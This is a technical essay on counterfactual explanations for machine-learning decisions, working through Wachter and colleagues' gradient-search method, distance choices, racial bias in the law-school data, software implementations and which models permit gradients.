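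The paper describes a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each and 941 weights, but these figures are inconsistent. If each unit's constant is counted as a weight, two hidden layers give 80 weights into the first layer, 420 into the second and 21 into the output, or 521 in total. A third hidden layer of 20 units would add 420 more, making 941. The results don't depend on which figure is correct.

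The table gives the results for three of the students, each in the order grades, LSAT, race.

| Student | Distance | Race free to take any value | Race fixed at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 (3.7, 48.0, 0), score 0.54 | Squared, unscaled | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 |
| | Squared, scaled | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 |
| | MAD-weighted | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| Person 3 (3.3, 28.0, 1), score −0.77 | Squared, unscaled | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
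| | Squared, scaled | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| | MAD-weighted | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| Person 5 (2.7, 18.3, 0), score −0.57 | Squared, unscaled | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| | Squared, scaled | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 |
| | MAD-weighted | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

When the distance is unscaled and race is free to vary, most of the change goes into race, because one unit of race moves the score more than one unit of any other feature. This produces meaningless counterfactuals, such as one in which person 5, who is white, gets an average score by having a race of −1.0. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would remove the negative numbers but still allow a race of 0.9.

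Wachter and colleagues correct this by running the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the result closer to the original. This is simple and works well for one yes/no feature, but each additional one doubles the number of runs. Russell estimates that covering the valid combinations in a dataset on home-equity loans would take about 4 million runs.

Once race is fixed, the counterfactuals found with the unscaled distance change the grades instead, to −1.6 for Person 2 and 8.4 for Person 5, on a scale that normally ends at 4. A change of one grade point adds as much to this distance as a change of one LSAT point, although it is a much larger change relative to how students vary. In *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022), which uses a version of the same data, the middle half of grades spans half a point (3.0 to 3.5), while the middle half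 of LSAT scores spans eight points (33 to 41).

Scaling brings the grades back into a normal range. But Wachter and colleagues' printed formula divides the square of each change by the standard deviation, which doesn't remove the units. If a bank recorded incomes in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the squares would be a million times larger and the standard deviation only a thousand times larger, so the same raise would add a thousand times as much to the distance. The formula should divide by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

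Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell probably did use the variance in the experiment. The results with race fixed suggest that the network is close to linear, with a grade point worth about two and a half LSAT points. With the spreads taken from the quartiles above, the printed formula gives Person 5 grades of about 4.6 and an LSAT of about 30. Dividing by the variance instead gives about 2.9 and 34.5, close to the paper's 2.9 and 34.1.

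Under the MAD-weighted distance, the counterfactuals leave grades unchanged. The quartiles imply a MAD of about 4 for the LSAT and 0.25 for grades, so a change of one MAD in the LSAT moves the score roughly six times as much as a change of one MAD in grades. By the linear argument of the previous section, only the LSAT should then change. The scaled squared distance had already kept the changes in grades to 0.1 or 0.2, so most of the improvement over the first attempt comes from putting the features on a common scale, and the absolute values remove the small changes in grades that remain.

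Wachter and colleagues turn the final results into sentences, such as this one for Person 1: "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted ..." The LSAT score is 32.4 for Person 2 and 34.9 for Person 5. Persons 3 and 4 would have needed LSAT scores of 33.5 and 35.8 respectively, and both would also have needed to be white.

### What a change of race shows

Together, the five sentences show how the network treats grades, LSAT scores and race. All five altered students are white, and those with lower grades need a higher LSAT score. For Persons 1, 2 and 5, who were already white, each LSAT point adds about 0.034 to the predicted score. On that basis, a white student with Person 3's grades and LSAT score would have a predicted score of about −0.19, but Person 3's was −0.77. The difference of 0.58 is the effect of race, so being Black lowers a student's predicted score by about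 as much as losing 17 LSAT points. The same calculation for Person 4 also gives 0.58.

When the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, Wachter and colleagues conclude that the model's treatment of that person depends on race. They can infer this because the distance adds up a separate term for each feature. If Person 3 could reach the target with the new LSAT and their own race, that counterfactual would be closer, and the search should have returned it. The inference assumes that the search found the closest counterfactual. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the change of race was needed by restoring the original race and reading the score.

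*FlipTest* (2019) supports the finding, reporting a negative weight for being Black and a positive one for being white in a regression model of the same first-year grades. Mothilal and colleagues found something similar in data on criminal defendants. In one of their counterfactuals, a defendant would have received bail had he been Caucasian, which they take as a sign of possible bias. Wachter and colleagues caution that the influence of race on a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because there may be a lawful justification.

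A feature can affect the score even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation for Person 2 mentions only the LSAT, but by the estimate above, a Black student with the same grades and the same LSAT of 48 would have scored about −0.04 instead of 0.54. Changing race would have had nearly the same effect as taking away 15.6 LSAT points. Race is missing from the explanation because the distance penalizes changing it more than changing the LSAT.

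Russell later applied a different classifier, a logistic regression, to the same five students and generated several explanations for each. For Persons 1 and 2, changing only their race to Black would have made the prediction below average. He notes that if the racial bias had been slightly weaker, the original method might never have revealed it, because changing the LSAT score would always have given a smaller distance.

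Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a more general danger in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Because the search for a counterfactual favors the features that are easiest to change, the explanation may conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and may lead people to believe that they controlled the outcome. This seems right, and a more carefully chosen distance would make the problem worse, because the more accurately the distance reflects how hard it is to change one's race, the less often race will appear in the explanation.

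A counterfactual can also change only the features that the model uses. *Counterfactual Fairness* argues that the exam scores and grades in these data are biased by race and sex. If so, a network trained without race could still disadvantage Black students through the LSAT, and its counterfactuals would never mention race. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions are.

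### The diabetes experiment

In the other experiment, Wachter and colleagues train a similar network on data about women of Pima heritage, with a larger set of eight inputs that includes age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They search for counterfactuals with a predicted risk of 0.5, using the MAD-weighted distance and keeping every feature within the range seen in the training data.

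The paper gives counterfactuals for three women. The first would have had a risk of 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3, and the second with a level of 169.5. The third would have needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Each counterfactual changes only one or two of the eight features, which is what the distance was supposed to achieve. The paper doesn't give the women's original readings, so it's unclear how large the changes are or whether each risk went up or down. It also doesn't compare this distance with another on these data.

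Wachter and colleagues want few changes because they expect such explanations to be easier to communicate and understand. The evidence that people prefer them is weak. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Over all three datasets, people's combined ratings had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with both the number of changed features and the total size of the changes.

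Only the mushroom dataset showed moderate to strong negative correlations, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But their scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so unless they reversed it before the analysis, a negative correlation would mean the opposite. The study also used a different search method, and with at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it could reliably detect only large effects. It doesn't refute the case for short explanations, but anyone who assumes that users will prefer them should probably test this.

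### When the MAD is zero

The MAD doesn't work for some features. If more than half of a bank's customers have never missed a payment, the median number of missed payments is zero, more than half of the distances from it are zero, and so the MAD is zero. Dividing by it makes the distance infinite for any change in missed payments, so the search can never return a counterfactual that changes them, however much they affect the model's output. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) and Russell both point out that the same happens with any yes/no feature for which more than half of people have the same value.

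Race in the law-school data is such a feature, since only 6% of the students identified as Black. The reported answers for Persons 3 and 4 change race, so Wachter and colleagues can't have applied the printed formula to it. They don't state what they used instead. If the MAD of the LSAT is 4, the estimates above imply that changing race added the equivalent of 3.6 to 4.2 MADs to the distance. If it had added less, the explanation for Person 2 would have changed race; if it had added more, Persons 3 and 4 would have kept their race and needed an LSAT above 50, on a test whose scale then ended at 48.

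That range is narrow, and the replacements in later work fall on both sides of it. Russell uses the standard deviation for yes/no features, multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable to a MAD. The correct constant for normally distributed data is about 0.67, with which a change of race adds 6.2 to the distance, but Russell prints its reciprocal, 1.48, which would add 2.8. Mothilal and colleagues add 1 for a change in any category, because a category's frequency is a poor guide to how hard it is to move into, as with a university degree, which is hard to get however many people have one.

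### When the data change but the model does not

Even when the MAD has a usable value, the resulting advice can be arbitrary. The loan applicant in the previous section was refused because her score was 1.1 too low. With a MAD of £8,000 for income and 3 years for time in the job, her closest counterfactual was another 5.5 years in the job.

Suppose the bank takes over a lender whose customers have more varied incomes, and recomputes the MADs on the combined records. The MAD of income rises from 8 to 15. One MAD of income now moves the score by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for one MAD of years. The closest counterfactual becomes £22,000 more income, at a distance of 1.47 MADs, while adding 5.5 years is still a distance of 1.83. Raising income becomes the closer change once the MAD of income passes 12.

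Whether the explanation mentions the applicant's salary or her length of service depends on how much other customers earn. The takeover changed neither the model nor the applicant, and both explanations were true before and after it.

Barocas and colleagues illustrate the same objection with two competing lenders. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income counts as much as a year in the job, while in the other's it takes $10,000, so the lenders may give the same person different advice. Barocas and colleagues object to any scale based only on the distribution of the training data, and would rather measure changes by the money, effort or time they require from the person. Their objection therefore also applies to most alternatives. Some methods divide by the range of each feature, which a single extreme value can stretch. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations,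 also lists the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, and finds that the choice of distance significantly affects the results.

No distance can fully represent how hard some features are to change. As *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, a distance is the same in both directions, while age only goes up. A bank could set its own difficulty weight for each feature and direction of change, but no single set of weights would suit every applicant. An applicant with an offer of a better-paid job can raise her income next week, while one who cares for a sick parent may find it easier to stay where she is and wait.

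## How the gradient search runs

Once someone has chosen the prediction loss and the distance, the procedure below searches for a counterfactual. It is the one Wachter and colleagues describe, with a tolerance and a limit on attempts added so that it always ends.

1. Choose the target y′, a tolerance around it, the allowed range of each feature and a modest first value of λ.
2. Pick a random starting point x′ within the allowed ranges.
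3. Run the model on x′ and compute the loss, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x′ by backpropagation.
5. Move x′ a small step against the gradient, using an optimiser such as Adam.
6. Clip x′, which means moving any feature that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the loss stops falling.
8. If the score is still outside the tolerance, raise λ and return to step 3 from the current x′. Give up after a set number of increases.
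9. Repeat everything from step 2 with other starting points, and return the closest x′ whose score is within the tolerance.

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. The network computes its score in layers, and backpropagation works back through those layers from the loss, multiplying the rates of change as it goes. Training only requires gradients for the weights, but a counterfactual search continues the calculation to the inputs, so a single backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature.

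The bank's two-feature model shows how the search differs from training. Its score is 0.05 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 0.2 × years in the job − 3. The applicant, with £30,000 and two years, scores −1.1 against a target of 0. At λ = 1, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the score is 2 × (−1.1) = −2.2. Training would multiply this by her data, giving −66 for the weight on income and −4.4 for the weight on years. The counterfactual search multiplies it by the weights instead, giving −0.11 for each £1,000 of income and −0.44 for each year in the job. Training combines the gradients from many customers before it changes the weights, while the search uses only this applicant's.

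*Counterfactual Training* alternates between gradient steps on the inputs and gradient steps on the weights. In each round, the software first changes the inputs to find counterfactuals, then updates the weights so that the model's later counterfactuals will look more like real data.

Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well, and used Adam throughout. Adam divides a running average of each feature's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. The size of a gradient therefore matters much less than its sign, and on the first step every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by almost the same amount, the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the applicant's income would rise by £100 and her time in the job by over a month, though the gradient for years is four times as large. It therefore makes sense to put the features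 on a common scale before the search as well as in the distance.

### The kink at "no change"

The MAD-weighted distance should leave most features unchanged, but ordinary gradient steps rarely achieve this. The absolute value of a change has a sharp corner at zero, as the absolute gap does at the target, so fixed-size steps jump back and forth across zero.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the changes in income and years, measured in MADs of £8,000 and 3 years. The loss at λ = 1 is then

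(−1.1 + 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂)² + |u₁| + |u₂|,

and its minimum adds 1.33 years and leaves income alone. Start from the applicant's own data with a step size of 0.5. The gradient of the prediction loss is −0.88 for income and −1.32 for years. Software usually takes the slope of |u| at the corner to be zero, so an ordinary step moves income by 0.44 MADs and years by 0.66.

A *proximal* step deals with the two parts of the loss separately. It first moves against the gradient of the prediction loss alone, which gives the same 0.44 and 0.66. Then it shrinks each change towards zero by the step size, and sets any change smaller than that to exactly zero. If v is the change after the first half and η the step size, the result is

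u = sign(v) · max(|v| − η, 0).

This operation is called *soft thresholding*. The income change of 0.44 is below 0.5, so it becomes zero. The change in years falls from 0.66 to 0.16 MADs, or about half a year. The next three steps go as follows.

| Step | Ordinary: income | Ordinary: years | Proximal: income | Proximal: years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +£3,520 | +1.98 | 0 | +0.48 |
| 2 | +£1,210 | +1.43 | 0 | +0.79 |
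| 3 | −£380 | +1.29 | 0 | +0.98 |
| 4 | +£6,380 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.11 |

The ordinary steps bring the years close to the right value, but income keeps jumping across its starting value. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller, and at a step size of 0.01 the leftover change in income would be at most about £130. It would almost never be zero, though, so in a model with twenty features the explanation might list twenty changes. The proximal steps approach 1.33 years and never change income.

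Adam gives each feature its own effective step size, so the threshold has to match each one. It is simpler to reset small changes after the search, as Mothilal and colleagues do. Sanderson and colleagues count a feature as changed only if it has moved by more than a user-set amount. Wachter and colleagues print grades to one decimal place, so a leftover change of 0.03 in a student's grades would not appear in their tables.

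### Local minima and the starting point

In a simple example, a model has one feature and the target score is 0.5. The score is 0.5 when the feature is 20, falls steadily to 0 at 45, then climbs more steeply and reaches 0.5 again at 55. An applicant at 40 scores 0.1, and the nearest counterfactual is 55, a change of 15. But at 40, the score rises by 0.02 for each unit the feature decreases, so the first gradient step lowers the feature. If λ is large enough, later steps continue towards 20, which is a change of 20. The distance term doesn't change this direction, because it grows equally fast both ways. To reach 55, the search would have to pass through lower scores.

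So the search returns a valid counterfactual that is not the nearest one. If the score on the lower side peaked at 0.45, the search would fail, although 55 would still be a valid counterfactual. Only an exact solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, or that none exists.

Random restarts help here. If the starting points are drawn uniformly between 20 and 60, each has a three in eight chance of falling above 45 and leading to 55. Five starts all miss 55 about 10% of the time, and ten starts about 1%. In a model with many features, the region that leads to the best answer may be a far smaller share of the possible starting points, and nobody knows in advance how small.

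Sanderson and colleagues restart the search differently. Their program, GradCFA, starts at random values and runs Adam until the loss settles. If the loss is still above a threshold, it adds random noise to the features that have already changed and runs the optimiser again. Adding noise lowered the average distance from 0.23 to 0.15 on a credit approval dataset, and also lowered it on datasets about obesity and fetal health. They ran the version without noise for the same number of iterations, so the gain doesn't come just from a longer search. But they tuned the settings on the test data, and their loss has extra terms for realism and variety that may create additional local minima. The gain might not be the same size with the simpler loss.

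Wachter and colleagues propose offering the different minima as a set of alternative explanations. This is reasonable, because an applicant who hears about both 20 and 55 learns more than one who hears only about the nearer. A single answer is harder to defend, because two applicants with identical data could get opposite advice if the program drew different random numbers. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. This objection is strong against one explanation presented as the closest, but much weaker against a list, provided that the bank uses the same starting points for everyone and orders the results by distance. Even a list depends partly on luck, since three random starts in the example would all end at 20 about a quarter of the time.

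Starting the search from the applicant's own data avoids the randomness, but small differences in those data can then change the result a great deal. A search that starts at 44 would end at 20, while one that starts at 46 would end at 55. Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the nearest counterfactual switches from 20 to 55 at their midpoint, 37.5. Even a perfect search would give different answers to applicants at 37 and 38, but each of them is about equally far from both answers, so it matters little which one they get. The gradient search switches at 45 instead, so an applicant at 44 gets a counterfactual 24 away when another is only 11 away.

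### What the software does

Published implementations simplify the procedure in different ways. Alibi comes closest to the original treatment of λ. It tries distance weights from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰, which in the original convention means raising λ from 10 to 10 billion. Once it finds a range in which counterfactuals exist, it repeatedly halves that range to find the smallest λ that still works, then returns the closest valid point from the whole search. The documentation can mislead anyone who adjusts these settings, because the reference page from Seldon, the library's publisher, describes this weight as applying to the prediction loss, which contradicts the formula in the library's own explanation of the method.

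JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Handling Generators* gives the general objective used in the Julia package CounterfactualExplanations.jl. The objective puts a constant weight on the penalty, and users can choose the optimiser. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Reference* covers the starting point and the stopping rules. The source code of rocelib, a Python library, shows a complete version of the search in a few dozen lines.

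| | Alibi | CounterfactualExplanations.jl | rocelib |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Raised from 10, then refined | Constant | Constant, nominally 10 |
| Start | The original input | The original input plus a small random change | The original input |
| Normal end of a search | Up to 10 values of λ, with up to 1,000 steps each | Probability passes a threshold | Probability passes 0.501 |
| Other limits | Moves to another λ after 50 successes or 50 failures in a row | Number of steps, optional time limit | Half a minute |

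None of the three restarts from distant points by default. The small random change in the Julia package would not help the applicant at 40 unless it moved her past 45. Alibi's rule of 50 failures saves time but may cut off a search that was making slow progress.

The value of λ in rocelib is nominal because the program adds the prediction loss to each feature's distance before summing, which counts the loss once per feature. With 20 features, the effective λ is 200. When the search fails, the program prints a warning but still returns the last point it reached, so users must check the result.

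A search that stops at a probability threshold produces a valid counterfactual, but not necessarily one close to the original input. By default, JuliaTrustworthyAI's package defines a search as "converged" when the probability passes the threshold, even if the loss is still falling. In an example from an early version, on JuliaHub, the search started at a probability of 0.0003 and stopped after 70 steps at 0.753, just past the threshold of 0.75. The package later added an option to continue while the objective improved, and the current version can also continue until the gradients are small.

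The difference matters for sparse explanations. Suppose the bank runs rocelib's search on the applicant with both features measured in MADs. Adam raises income and years in the job at nearly the same pace, and the probability passes the threshold when each has risen by about 1.1 MADs. The bank would tell her that she needed £8,800 more income and 3.3 more years in the job, a distance of 2.2. Another 5.5 years alone would have been enough, at a distance of 1.83. The absolute distance favours changing one feature, but the search ends before this takes effect. Stopping early does prevent the overshoot that cross-entropy would otherwise cause.

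*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for comparing counterfactual methods. Its version of Wachter and colleagues' method uses cross-entropy and an initial weight of 0.01 on the distance, equivalent to a λ of 100. A user on GitHub points to a line of code that periodically lowers this weight by 0.05, and asks whether the first reduction makes it negative. If the user has read the code correctly, the first reduction changes the weight to −0.04, and from then on the distance term lowers the loss as the search moves away from the applicant's data.

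### Measured success and speed

Recent comparisons suggest that the original method finds close counterfactuals but, as Leofante and colleagues found, does not always reach the desired decision. Sanderson and colleagues compared it with three later methods on the credit approval data. Its average distance was 0.03, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the others, and it changed 10% of the features, compared with 18% to 56%. The model gave the desired class an average probability of 0.56, the lowest of the four methods. A method that looks for the nearest point across the boundary ought to end just above 0.5, although Sanderson and colleagues treat a higher probability as better. The average also doesn't show how many individual searches failed.

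The running times come from the 2021 benchmark, which Pawelczyk and colleagues ran on an ordinary laptop processor. They used a neural network with three small hidden layers and a logistic regression for each of the income, reoffending and credit datasets. The success rate is the share of searches that changed the model's decision.

| Data | Neural network: success | Neural network: mean time | Logistic regression: success | Logistic regression: mean time |
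|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 50% | 15.72 s | 100% | 0.03 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66% | 10.90 s | 100% | 0.02 s |
| Credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 100% | 0.02 s | 100% | 0.01 s |

Every search on logistic regression succeeded, because the model's logit is linear and there are no local minima or flat regions to get stuck in. All the failures occurred with neural networks. The long average times probably reflect a time limit more than the time needed to compute gradients. If successful searches took well under a second or two and failed ones ran for 30 seconds, the limit in rocelib, the means would be roughly 15 and 10 seconds, very close to the reported figures.

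The 50% figure is best read as a result for one program with one set of settings, because the use of gradients does not fully explain it. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, also follows gradients, and it succeeded every time on the same networks in less than 0.3 seconds. Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances, also succeeded every time and took about 0.01 seconds.

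The benchmark also counts unnecessary changes. For each counterfactual, Pawelczyk and colleagues reset one feature at a time to its original value and checked whether the decision held. On the credit data, which have 11 features, the original method made an average of 6.56 unnecessary changes with the neural network and 6.12 with logistic regression. DiCE made about 0.6 with either. (The Julia package also reports a measure called "redundancy", but there it means the number of features that stayed the *same*, so a high value is good.)

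The logistic regression figure is the more informative of the two because, with a linear score and an absolute distance, the best counterfactual normally changes a single feature. Most of those six changes must therefore come from how the program searches. The negative weight might explain some of them, but searches that finish in a hundredth of a second have probably ended before the first reduction. Early stopping and leftover changes at the kink seem more likely causes. They might also explain why Sanderson and colleagues, who ignore very small changes, found so few changed features with the same method.

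Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues measured how far the counterfactual moves when the input changes slightly, or how much it varies between random starts. A bank could test both quickly on its own model. At 0.02 seconds per search, fifty restarts take one second.

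## What differentiability requires of the model and its inputs

All the searches in that benchmark ran on neural networks or logistic regressions. The same program would get no information about which way to move if it ran on a random forest. The usual explanation is that a random forest isn't differentiable, but strictly speaking, many neural networks aren't either.

A function is differentiable at a point if it looks like a straight line (or, with several features, a flat plane) once one zooms in far enough. For a small change h in the input,

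f(x + h) = f(x) + g·h + an error that shrinks faster than h,

and g is the gradient. Many neural networks consist of *rectified linear units*, which compute max(0, z) for some weighted sum z of their inputs. Take a unit that computes max(0, 0.05 × income − 2), with income in thousands of pounds. Its slope is zero below £40,000 and 0.05 above. At exactly £40,000 it has a kink and no slope at all. This hardly matters, because a search almost never lands exactly on the kink, and if it does, the software simply uses the slope from one side. (The kink in the distance at "no change" caused trouble only because the best answer usually lies on it.)

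A decision tree also has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient can't guide the search. Suppose a tree gives a score of 0.2 to incomes up to £44,000 and 0.7 to incomes above that. Its gradient is undefined at £44,000 and zero everywhere else. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the prediction loss is flat, so raising λ has no effect and the search stays at £30,000. Starting from a random income of £60,000 doesn't help much, because the prediction loss is flat there too and the distance term pulls the income down past £44,000 and back to £30,000. A program that kept the closest input it found that passed the threshold would correctly report a figure just above £44,000. But with several features, the distance term pulls them all back along a path that doesn't depend on the model, and this path may cross the decision boundary far from the nearest counterfactual.

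The search therefore needs something different from textbook differentiability:

- The gradient exists at almost every input.
- It is not zero across the region that the search has to cross.
- Whoever runs the search can compute it.
- The inputs can move continuously, so that a small step leads to another possible input.

Even then, the gradient is useful only if it points towards the target. For the applicant at 40 in the previous section, the gradient was well defined, but following it led away from the nearest counterfactual.

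### Which models meet these conditions

A neural network usually meets all four requirements if its inputs are quantities such as income and the bank holds the weights. It can still have flat regions. The gradient is zero if every rectified unit in a layer is off, and nearly zero if the output is saturated.

Logistic regression is the easiest case, because the gradient of its logit is the list of weights, which is the same everywhere. Even an outsider can work it out if the bank returns precise probabilities. For the bank's two-feature formula, three queries are enough: one with the applicant's own data, one with £1,000 more income and one with an extra year in the job. Converting the three probabilities to logits and subtracting the first from each of the others gives the weights, 0.05 and 0.2.

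A random forest averages the scores of many trees. If it has a hundred trees like the one above, with thresholds £100 apart between £40,000 and £50,000, each threshold that the applicant's income passes raises the average score by 0.005, so an extra £1,000 in this range adds 0.05. Over the whole range the score rises steadily, but in small steps, and the gradient on each step is zero. In *FOCUS*, a paper on counterfactuals for tree ensembles, Lucic and Haned (2019) write each node of a tree as a product of factors that are 1 if a feature is on the right side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The gradient is zero because these factors never change gradually.

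The same goes for *gradient-boosted trees*, despite the name. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each reducing the errors of the earlier ones. The gradient in the name is that of the training loss with respect to the model's predictions, not that of the score with respect to an input such as an applicant's income.

Nearest-neighbour models score an applicant by the outcomes of the most similar past customers. Suppose one customer who earned £20,000 defaulted (0) and another who earned £50,000 repaid (1). A model that copies the outcome of the closer customer gives a score of 0 below £35,000 and 1 above, so its gradient is zero on either side of that threshold. A model that averages both outcomes, with weights that fall smoothly with distance, has a useful gradient. With weights of exp(−distance/10), where distance is in thousands of pounds, an income of £30,000 scores 0.27 and £31,000 scores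 0.31.

Sometimes the model has a gradient but the person searching for a counterfactual can't access it. If an interface returns only "approved" or "refused", its output is a step function of the inputs, whatever model is behind it.

A bank can also lose the gradient before the data reach the model. Suppose it sorts incomes into bands of £20,000 and gives a neural network only the number of the band. By the chain rule,

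change in score per £1 = (change in score per band) × (change in band per £1).

If income is converted to a band number before it enters the network, the derivative of the band number with respect to income is zero except at the edges of the bands. The gradient of the network's output with respect to income is therefore also zero except at those edges, however smooth the network is. If the search changes the band number instead, it may end at band 2.4, which no income produces. Traditional credit scorecards often combine this kind of banding with logistic regression, so the method can fail even on a linear model.

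*Tabular foundation models* are a harder case. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that the company Prior Labs trains once, on artificial datasets. A bank then gives the network its past loans and a new applicant's data, and the network predicts her outcome without changing its weights. A counterfactual search would hold the weights and past loans fixed and vary only her row. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the last stage of the classifier is a smooth nearest-neighbour average of the kind just described, except that the network learns which past cases count as similar. The prediction should therefore have a gradient with respect to her row.

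How the software prepares the data determines whether the gradient is complete. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer version that gives the network each value in two forms, a scaled value that changes smoothly and a rank among the training values in the same column. If past customers earned £30,000 and £34,000 and none earned an amount in between, raising an applicant's income from £31,000 to £33,000 leaves its rank unchanged. Backpropagation through the rank gives zero, so the gradient reflects the scaled value but omits the effect of the rank. The gradient could then be too small or even have the wrong sign, and the error would be hard to notice because the gradient isn't zero.

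TabPFN has an option called "differentiable_input", which is off by default according to mlr3extralearners' *TabPFN Classification Learner*, the documentation for an R interface. The option appears to skip much of the usual data preparation, so the bank would still have to check any counterfactual on the model as it normally runs.

Prior Labs publishes the weights of TabPFN-3.5, but the licence forbids using them in production or using their outputs in a company's commercial decisions. A lender therefore needs a commercial licence, for either a hosted interface or its own installation. The hosted interface provides predictions, which are not enough for backpropagation.

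The table assumes that the features are quantities such as income and, except in the fifth row, that the bank holds the model.

| Model | Gradient exists almost everywhere | Gradient is not zero | Searcher can compute it | Inputs move continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | Yes | No | Yes, but it is always zero | Yes |
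| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Only with smooth weights | Yes | Yes |
| Interface that returns only labels | Yes | No, for the labels | No, for the model behind them | Yes |
| Network behind a binning step | Yes | No, with respect to income | Yes, but only with respect to the band | No, the band number jumps |
| TabPFN | Yes | Yes, but it may be incomplete | With the weights, not through a hosted interface | Yes, apart from the ranks |

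### The black box in the title

The title of the 2017 paper refers to explanations "without opening the black box". Wachter and colleagues use this phrase because a counterfactual contains only input values and outputs. The applicant needs nothing more, but whoever has to find the £45,000 figure also needs the model's weights, because backpropagation uses those in every layer between the input and the score.

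The title is defensible if "opening" the black box means understanding the model's interior. Backpropagation is automatic, so an engineer can run it without knowing what any unit in the network represents. Wachter and colleagues probably meant "opening" in this sense, since they complain that nobody can convey millions of interconnected variables to a layperson. Mothilal and colleagues use "black box" in a similar way. They assume a differentiable model throughout but still call it "a black box to end users". However, the title is wrong under the definition used by Lucic and Haned, who reserve "black box" for methods that only submit inputs and read outputs, and who class the 2017 method with those that use a model's inner workings.

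Outsiders who can only query the bank's model, such as journalists or regulators, can confirm that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. But without gradients they can't run the 2017 search to see whether a smaller change would also have been enough, so they have to trust the bank about that. The bank could release gradients, but for a logistic regression one gradient of the logit contains all the weights, so the bank would be giving away the model it wanted to keep secret. Outsiders could estimate gradients from returned scores, but that takes many more queries.

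The model's internals can therefore stay hidden from the applicant, and nobody has to understand them. But the organisation that computes the explanation needs access to them or some substitute for the gradient.

### Categories and whole numbers

The condition on inputs can fail even for an ordinary neural network, because many features are not quantities. A bank might record whether an applicant rents, owns her home or lives with family. *One-hot encoding* turns this into three columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The network has a gradient for each column because it can mathematically accept values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4, but these values don't correspond to any real housing status.

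Mothilal and colleagues let each column take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, which is called *relaxation*. They add a heavy penalty if a feature's columns don't sum to 1, and at the end they pick the category with the largest value. This keeps the result in a valid form, but the rounding can change the input enough that the model no longer gives the desired prediction.

Suppose the bank's two-feature formula also gives 2.75 points for owning a home and none for renting or living with family. The applicant rents, so her score is still −1.1. Suppose also that the distance adds the changes in the three housing columns to the other features' changes in MADs. Moving 0.4 from "rents" to "owns" raises her score by 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.1, which reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.8. An extra 5.5 years in the job would do the same at a distance of 1.83, so with a large λ the search changes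 housing instead. The columns are then 0.6 for "rents", 0.4 for "owns" and 0 for living with family, which sum to 1 as required. Because "rents" is still the largest, rounding returns the application the bank has already refused.

Becoming an outright owner would raise her score to 1.65, but that change has a distance of 2. The nearest counterfactual she could achieve is the extra 5.5 years. The search missed it because a fractional value for home ownership, which no applicant can have, was closer than any possible change.

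A different penalty can discourage fractions. If z_j is the value in column j, then

Σⱼ z_j(1 − z_j)

is zero only when every column is 0 or 1. The search above would have incurred 0.24 for "rents" and 0.24 for "owns". The drawback is that each category becomes a local minimum, since any move away from it raises the penalty, and a heavy weight from the start can trap the search in the applicant's present category. It therefore makes sense to begin with a small weight and increase it.

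A safer method is to fix the category, search over the other features and repeat for each category, as Wachter and colleagues did with race. Here, keeping "rents" gives the extra 5.5 years at a distance of 1.83, which is correctly the closest, compared with 2 for "owns" and 3.83 for "lives with family". Categorical features are common, though, and with many of them there are soon too many combinations to try. In the German credit data that Mothilal and colleagues used, 15 of the 20 features are categorical. Their data on criminal defendants have five features, and only the number of earlier offences isn't categorical. They found valid and distinct counterfactuals hardest to generate with these data, and suspect that this was the reason.

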